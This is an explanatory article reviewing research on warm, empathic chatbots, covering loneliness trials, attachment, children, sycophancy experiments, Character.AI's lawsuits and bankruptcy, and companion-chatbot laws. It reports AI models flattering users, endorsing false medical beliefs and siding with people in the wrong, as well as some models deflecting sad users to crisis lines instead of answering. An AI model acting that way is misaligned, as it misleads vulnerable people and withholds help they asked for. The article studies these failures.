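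More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Users who say they feel better after a conversation could be right, even if chatbots harm them over the following months.

### From a good reply to a better life

The studies that asked people to rate single replies can't show whether a chatbot helps over time, because they didn't compare its users with similar people who did something else, weeks later. The dog owner might give a chatbot's condolences five out of five and still feel just as bad the next morning, or recover no faster than they would have without it. If the chatbot hadn't been there, they might have called their sister, who might have come to visit.

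People can follow a chatbot's advice without benefiting from it. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions*, describe a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute conversation. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had not measurably improved their wellbeing.

Ratings also change as people get used to a chatbot. After their survey, Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial with the same 2,028 adults. They used steering to make an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, warmer or colder. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. The coldest was formal and distant. Each participant talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

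After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones. An experiment with a single conversation would have overestimated how much people like warmth.

### What trials have found

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports some of the most encouraging results. *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), a summary published by an app company, says that in one experiment a brief chat with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human. Another of the paper's experiments found reductions over a week. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) notes that loneliness falls most when users feel heard. That makes perceived empathy a plausible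 cause, though people who come away less lonely may also remember the conversation more kindly. A week is too short to show what happens once the novelty wears off.

In a longer trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so something else, such as the time of year, could explain either change.

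People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. But the trial didn't assign how long each person used it, so someone having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial can't show much about people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion.

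The expressive voice made little difference. At equal amounts of use, people who heard either the expressive or the neutral voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 participants either talked to an AI companion or, as a control group, played word games. The companion had no detectable overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of roughly 0.4, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

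Kirk and colleagues had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. The table compares people who talked to the warm versions with people who talked to the cold ones. The first five results are on 100-point scales, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
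| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connections) | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so any effect of warmth on it was tiny. Warm conversations lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. However, the participants were ordinary adults, and the researchers told them when to talk and roughly what about. People who turn to a chatbot in severe distress may have more to gain.

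In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on examples of evidence-based therapy. They recruited 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the others went on a waiting list. Depression scores fell more than twice as far in the Therabot group as in the waiting-list group. Anxiety scores also fell in the Therabot group but hardly changed in the waiting-list group. The differences remained four weeks after the treatment ended.

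A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who get a new treatment expect to improve, and those still waiting may put off doing anything about their problem. The result is good evidence that Therabot was better than waiting, but it doesn't show that it was better than a self-help book.

### Was it the empathy that helped?

Therabot combined a warm manner, therapy techniques, regular attention and a place for users to disclose their troubles. The other trials give some idea of how much each contributes.

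A warm manner alone did not measurably improve health in Kirk's trial. But the warm versions of the model also produced false claims of personal experience, which good listening doesn't require. A model that was only attentive and kind might have done better. People preferred moderately warm versions to the warmest one, which fits this idea.

Kirk and colleagues also tested disclosure by randomly assigning people to discuss either their own emotional concerns or British politics. After a month, those who had discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (by 0.06 SD). In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, at the start of the month. Compared with them, the politics group improved a little and the emotional group stayed the same, so talking about emotions may have failed to help rather than caused harm. That comparison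 is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other. In Fang's trial, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on ChatGPT.

These experiments are more informative than surveys of people who choose to confide. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing. But unhappy people have more to confide, which could explain the whole pattern. It can't explain the results when researchers choose the topics, and the effects that remain are small.

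The word games and the political conversations also gave people something to do every day, so both comparisons control for attention and routine. Neither showed any sign that a sympathetic chatbot was better for people. Therabot's benefit therefore most likely came from its therapy techniques and from its users having more room to improve. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* likewise cites reduced anxiety and better wellbeing from structured mental health programmes, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support.

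Warmth could still matter indirectly, by keeping people at exercises they would otherwise give up. Researchers could test this with four groups of patients. Two groups would get the same therapy exercises, one from a warm chatbot and the other from a plain one, while the other two would get a warm or a plain chatbot without exercises. If warmth helps only by keeping people at the exercises, it should benefit the patients who have them and do little for those who don't.

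### Does AI replace human contact?

Someone who has already talked through their grief with a chatbot may not call a friend about it. If so, heavy users should be lonelier, but they would also be lonelier if loneliness drove people to chatbots in the first place. To separate the two, researchers can survey the same people more than once. In a simple version of this method, $L$ is loneliness, $U$ is chatbot use, and the numbers mark the first and second survey:

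$$L_2 = aL_1 + bU_1 \qquad U_2 = cU_1 + dL_1$$

If $b$ is positive, among equally lonely people, those who used chatbots more became lonelier later. If $d$ is positive, among people who used chatbots equally, the lonelier ones used them more later. Moen reports that Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn found both patterns in a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions.

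This method handles reverse causation fairly well, but it can't rule out a third factor that causes both chatbot use and loneliness. A man who loses his job in March might talk to a chatbot more in April and be lonelier in June because he misses his colleagues. In the analysis, his data would count as evidence that the chatbot made him lonelier.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Use at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing at the second. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used the chatbots heavily at the second survey saw other people less and had lower wellbeing. This could be because chatbots were displacing human contact, but the researchers asked about in-person contact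 only at the second survey, so some people may have lost contact with friends before turning to the chatbots. Almost two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out, and the heaviest users were less likely to return.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension to block the websites. Because the assignment was random, the results can't be explained by lonelier people choosing to use AI more. The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. By the formula used for the health-care studies, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The difference remained two weeks after people could use AI again.

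Participants knew which group they were in, and those who completed the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with about $6 for one day. The money or a sense of achievement could have influenced their answers, but in that case their general mood should also have improved, and it did not.

This result is weak evidence about *empathic* AI, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. A chatbot may therefore displace human contact by being useful, and making it less warm wouldn't change that. The effect of the break didn't depend on how long people normally spent on AI each day, but people who had used ChatGPT for more months or years benefited more.

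*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of personal conversations with AI on 1,364 people. For three weeks, they either discussed matters such as relationships and careers with an AI or used no AI. One version of the AI affirmed whatever users thought, while another stayed neutral. Users of the affirming version spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, but found that time slightly less satisfying (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain part of the difference in satisfaction.

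In a separate experiment by the same group, people who had just talked once with the affirming AI expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They were also more inclined to feel they had talked about the problem enough. Both could eventually lead someone to call friends less, though three weeks weren't long enough to show it.

### Do people become less empathic themselves?

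People who get used to a listener with no needs of its own might become worse at listening to others. None of these trials tested whether participants' empathy changed over time. The closest evidence is another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either an affirming or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the affirming AI didn't blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one.

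That is mildly reassuring, but one conversation can't show whether people lose a habit over years. A better study would spend several months following people who use AI companions and people who are taking a break from theirs. Because people are poor judges of their own listening, the researchers could ask each participant's friends whether the participant had become a better or worse listener.

### Attachment and addiction

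In psychology, attachment means more than fondness. A child who is attached to a parent goes to the parent when frightened, protests at separation and explores more confidently when the parent is near. Addiction means losing control over a habit and continuing it despite serious harm. Someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot every day without being attached or addicted to it.

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), the review concluded that people can form personally meaningful connections, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Either could still exist, since the studies may not have measured the right things.

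Measurement is a general problem in this research. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many questionnaires on AI dependence are adapted from older ones about social media or smartphones, and they may mix up emotional and practical dependence. A programmer who can't finish a project without ChatGPT and a widower who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it could get similar scores. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* describes work that defines AI addiction partly as excessive attachment, which makes the two hard to tell apart. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 22 empirical studies and judged the evidence moderate in six and weaker in the other 16.

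*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some people grieve when a company changes a companion chatbot's personality in an update. At the end of Kirk's trial, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the model, and the odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after one conversation. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so politeness probably explains some of the goodbyes.

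Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants liked the model less over time but became sadder when conversations ended, which they treated as a possible early sign of dependence. This pattern was about 9 percentage points more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version of the model than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. It is worth following up, but it falls well short of addiction. Sadness rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, so some may have been sad that a routine was ending even if they had come to find it a little dull.

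Other results also suggest that dependence isn't typical. In the 21-day trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Participants in Fang's trial averaged only 1.45 on a five-point scale of emotional dependence after their first week. In a survey of companion users described in MIT Media Lab's *supportive addictive abusive how ai companions affect our mental health*, 15% logged on daily, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. These figures could still hide serious problems among a small percentage of users, which would be a lot of people given how many use companions.

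### Children and teenagers

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI for company depend heavily on the question asked. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, while Ibrahim and colleagues put the share who turn to chatbots for personal support at 12%. Much of the gap probably comes from teenagers who use companions out of curiosity or for fun.

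The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that more than half of them used chatbots, and that two to four children in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes a Drexel University study in which some teenagers worried that their attachments to companion chatbots were becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline.

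Sherry Turkle fears that AI affects younger children's development. For her 2026 book *Artificial Intimacy*, she interviewed parents whose children were convinced there was a person inside the computer or phone. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, quotes her view that AI affects "basic childhood processes of distinguishing people from inanimate objects".

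In the interviews, some parents said their children believe this, but the interviews can't show how common the belief is, how long it lasts or whether chatbots caused it. Young children also talk to dolls and worry about hurting a teddy bear's feelings, and they grow out of it. A chatbot might make the belief harder to outgrow because, unlike a teddy bear, it answers. To test this, researchers would have to ask the children themselves, include some who don't use chatbots, and follow up a year or two later.

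Turkle also thinks that adults who use chatbots heavily don't do much better, and there is experimental evidence on this point. In Kirk's trial, participants who spent four weeks with a warm version were more inclined to believe that AI is conscious and has feelings than those with a cold version, by about 5 points out of 100, though most still didn't believe it.

The trials by Kirk and Fang tested adults, whose friendships and social skills were already established. A chatbot that has no effect on a 40-year-old's social life might still affect a 12-year-old who is learning to make up with a friend after an argument. Few parents would let researchers assign their child an AI companion, but many might agree to a trial like Zhao's, in which children who already use one take a break from it.

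## When does a warm reply work against the person?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has felt low since his father had a heart attack. He lives alone, but he worries less now because he has read that coughing hard can stop a heart attack. The claim is a hoax, and if he gets chest pain and coughs instead of calling an ambulance, he could die.

The false belief comforts him, so the easiest way to keep him comfortable is to agree with it. A good nurse would say she was sorry about his father, tell him that coughing won't help and explain what to do if he ever has chest pain. A chatbot could do the same in one short message, so it doesn't have to choose between comfort and honesty. But a model that has learned to sound warm may also have learned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

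### Training models to be warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether this happens. (Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the three-week trial of an affirming AI.) The three researchers started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 replies to factual questions, requests for advice, technical problems and other messages. They instructed GPT-4o to make every reply sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts, then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

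They tested each model before and after this training on four sets of questions with checkable answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the set. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as a sentence about feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

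| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap, so sadness seems to matter more than emotion in general. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages, so that range probably refers to the models and conditions with the worst results.

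The man with the coughing theory is sad, wrong and asking about medicine. This combination is close to the worst case for a warm model. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) uses the same hoax as an example. Most models reject it, but a warmer one might start by calling coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

### Was warmth to blame?

Training a model on almost anything can damage its existing abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

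The most informative check used the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Three of the larger models, trained on these replies, had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the original models. If the conversations or the training procedure had caused the warm models' extra errors, cold training should have caused them too. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also increased errors, but less and not as consistently.

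Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the cold replies had been rewritten too. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three small models on it, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. The original replies did about as much harm. Llama's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. DeepSeek's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 49% to 44% with warm replies and to 35% with the original ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the damage came from training on long, varied conversations that had little in common with the test questions.

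Both results could be right. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about eight billion adjustable numbers, and the one model that lost broad knowledge in the original study was about the same size. A small model may forget facts whatever the tone of its new training data, while a larger one may keep its knowledge but learn to agree too readily. Cold training may also have made the larger models more accurate by teaching them to answer directly, which would have hidden some of the damage done by the data. Training the larger models on the unchanged replies would settle this.

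Even if warmth is the cause, the rewritten replies combined several kinds of it, with more expressions of empathy, more informal language and more validation of what the user had said. Validation such as "you're right to trust your instincts" might make a model worse at medicine, because a model trained on thousands of validating replies could learn to validate false statements along with true ones. Sympathy such as "I'm so sorry about your father" shouldn't have that effect. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody has yet trained separate models on each kind of warmth.

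Part of the tendency may come from earlier training on human judgements. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* describes research on five assistants in which human raters sometimes preferred a convincing reply that confirmed their beliefs over an accurate one. A model trained on such ratings learns to agree before anyone tries to make it warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human writing may also contribute, since people often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship.

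A model can also fail a sad user without agreeing with him. Shi and colleagues' EmoFact test adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after a question. These remarks made models more honest on one test but worse at medical reasoning in five of six cases. The score of a Llama model with no extra training fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes recommended crisis services instead of answering. Replying to the man's message with a helpline number would not change his belief about coughing.

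### Turning love up and down

Other evidence comes from steering Claude with its emotion vectors, which involves no new training. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude messages that made very unlikely claims and measured how sycophantic and how harsh its replies were. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the replies more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made the replies less sycophantic but harsher.

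In one message, a user says they painted a flood six months before it happened and are now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explains that people remember coincidences and forget misses. It suggests painting something specific, dating it and sealing it in front of a witness, and says the fear is real and worth talking to someone about. With the "loving" vector added, Claude tells the user that their art connects past, present and future and is a "profound gift". With that vector subtracted, it makes much the same points as it does without steering, but more bluntly. Subtracting the "calm" vector makes the reply worse. Claude swears, tells the user they are having a mental breakdown and orders them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

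So turning warmth down isn't a good way to prevent flattery. The harsh reply is closer to the truth than the loving one, but a frightened person might well stop reading it. The unsteered reply is both kind and candid, and is the best of the four.

One explanation for these results is that warm emotions come with a desire for approval. A follow-up experiment tested this in two other models, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, they gave sycophantic replies to about 20% and 17% of the test messages. Steering towards a blend of "happy", "loving" and "proud" raised these rates, and steering towards a blend of approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing raised them to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma.

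The two blends overlap, however, so the experimenters subtracted from each the part it shared with the other. The rest of the happy blend still increased sycophancy, while the rest of the approval-seeking blend reduced it and the replies stayed warm. This counts against the idea that approval-seeking drives the flattery, and suggests that an assistant can become less sycophantic without losing its warm tone. But after subtraction, a direction may no longer match its name. Approval-seeking without the happiness might be closer to caution, for example, which would also make an assistant less likely to endorse a wild claim.

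When researchers steered Claude away from warmth, it became harsh. This effect appeared only partly in Qwen and not at all in Gemma, so it may depend on how a particular company trained its model.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Anyone can look up whether a belief about heart attacks is true, but most personal advice can't be checked that way, and an AI can flatter people without getting a fact wrong. For example, it might tell someone who says "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

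Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions, on average, 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

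Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to chat with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. One version of the AI endorsed what the participant had done and the other disapproved. Participants who got the endorsing version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who got the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour.

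The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which participants imagined being in a conflict, read one reply and wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

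**A friendly tone made little difference to these judgements.** In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote both kinds of reply in a warm, human-like style and in a neutral one. Flattery had much the same effect in either style, and disapproving replies left people about as willing to make up whether they were warm or neutral. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to be both kind and honest, but it also means that a company can't solve the problem by making its chatbot sound more like a machine.

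Telling people that an AI had written the advice didn't protect them either. They trusted it less than advice labelled as human, but it influenced them just as much.

An important weakness of these experiments is that they compared endorsement with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. Ibrahim and Hafner's affirming AI didn't make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did, which could mean that flattery has little effect by itself. But when Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies, many people took them as agreement, so replies meant to be neutral may still be mildly flattering.

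### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

A model can produce a reply that is both, as Claude did for the frightened painter. It is harder to train a model to do this reliably, including when a sad user pushes back.

Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task. They built 4,803 training examples in which GPT-4o answered mathematical and legal questions directly, medical and safety questions professionally, requests for emotional support warmly, and questions that invite flattery firmly. For comparison, they also trained models on warm answers to all the same questions.

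Most of the loss in factual accuracy disappeared in both versions. With warm answers throughout, Llama's accuracy stayed at 74% on common misconceptions and 59% on medical exam questions. So training a model on warm replies doesn't have to make it less accurate on facts, as long as the training questions resemble the ones it will have to answer.

Honesty was harder to preserve. One test pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. The table shows the share of honest results.

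| Model | Before training | Warm tone throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Using a warm tone throughout made all three models less honest. Matching the tone left each model more honest than constant warmth did, but only Qwen ended up more honest than it started. Flattery also remained very common. The tone-matched Llama resisted it in only 9.6% of test cases, up from 3.7%.

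In a preliminary experiment with one small model, Shi and colleagues rewarded empathetic replies during reinforcement learning. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell. The reward also covered length and general quality, but apparently that wasn't enough to protect accuracy. An obvious next step is to reward empathy and correctness together, so that a kind but false reply gets no reward.

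Steering only partly separates warmth from flattery. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2, a small 2023 model, warmer and less sycophantic at the same time.

| Steering | Sycophancy score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Away from sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Towards warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
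| Both at once | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both at once, with the overlap removed | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy alone removed more than half of the model's warmth. Removing the overlap between the warmth and sycophancy directions restored some of it, but the model was still less warm than at the start. Adding warmth didn't increase sycophancy, although that may be because sycophancy was already so high.

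Results from a widely used product are more encouraging. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was also twice as high when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%), which they did most often about relationships. Anthropic thinks the cause is a combination of this pressure, hearing only one side of the story, and Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic.

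The company then invented relationship problems that included this kind of pressure, and trained newer models on them. For each problem, one copy of Claude wrote two replies and another graded them against Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. In a deliberately difficult test, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. The test also didn't measure whether users found the new model less kind.

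Anthropic had three models from late 2025 take over old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. These figures look worse than they are, because the company hadn't selected conversations that needed correcting. It attributes the differences between the models to a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, but testers sometimes found this excessive, so it gave up some of that candour in Opus.

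There is good evidence that training a model to be warm needn't make it worse at facts. The evidence is weaker for honesty under pressure, where every method so far has reduced the problem without removing it. The experiments on training and steering also used small or older models, and today's best models may be better at being tactful. To find out, researchers could give current models messages like the one about coughing, have doctors check the facts in the replies, and ask the senders whether they felt comforted.

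### Why flattery pays

After a chatbot has helped the dog owner, they might close the app and ring their sister. A friend would be pleased, but a company that measures success by the length and number of conversations would record one short visit and perhaps no later ones.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the AI again. If developers train a model on users' ratings, or choose the version that brings more people back, they will tend to end up with a more flattering model, even if nobody decides to flatter users.

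The incentive varies by product. Long conversations use more computing power, so a service with a fixed monthly price gains more from users who keep subscribing than from users who talk for hours. Good advice may persuade someone to renew. Participants in these experiments also said only that they would come back, and nobody checked whether they did. Companies have reasons to limit flattery too, since it can embarrass them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality because of concerns about sycophancy.

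The pressure is greatest on companion chatbots, where the relationship is the product. Character.AI is the best-known case. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to one of its characters, and she alleged that the company designed its product to make children emotionally dependent. Other families brought similar cases. In November 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations, and in January 2026 it and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with several families. The settlements did not establish whether the design had contributed to the deaths.

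Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at over $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bankruptcy shows that strong attachment among users isn't enough to keep a company in business, though it doesn't prove that the lawsuits ruined Character.AI.

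It also exposed a privacy risk. People had told Character.AI's characters things they might not tell a friend, and those conversations became part of what the company could sell. TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In announcing the auction, Character.AI said that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. A warm reply encourages people to confide, but they can't know who will later own the conversation.

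### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use a camera to judge whether staff are enthusiastic, and a school may not use one to find bored pupils. This protects people from someone with power over them who relies on a doubtful reading of their faces. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices but, according to the European Commission's guidelines, not from written text. It also doesn't apply at home, so a companion chatbot may infer from a user's messages that she is lonely.

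New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, and the operator must take steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

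These two laws address the most urgent danger, a chatbot that carries on as usual with someone who is suicidal, and the simplest deception, a chatbot that passes for a person. They do much less about flattery and dependence. Reminding users that the adviser is a machine is unlikely to help much, since labelling advice as AI didn't weaken its influence in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted features that encourage excessive use, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that restriction. Neither law was written to govern what happens to intimate conversations when a company is sold.

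China's draft rules for human-like AI services, which its Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025, deal with dependence more directly. They would prohibit providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, let them leave easily, and have a human take over if a user threatened suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The draft would also bar providers from using misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and this provision comes closest to covering harmful flattery. But regulators would find it hard to prove what a company's design goal was, and a model can mislead someone without anyone intending it. Requiring providers to watch for signs of dependence also gives them a reason to analyse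 users' emotions more closely.

None of these rules sets a standard for how often a chatbot may agree with a sad person who is wrong. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to test for sycophancy before releasing a model. Such a test would have to include messages like the one about coughing, because the warm models in Ibrahim's study did well on the standard tests but made more mistakes when users were sad.
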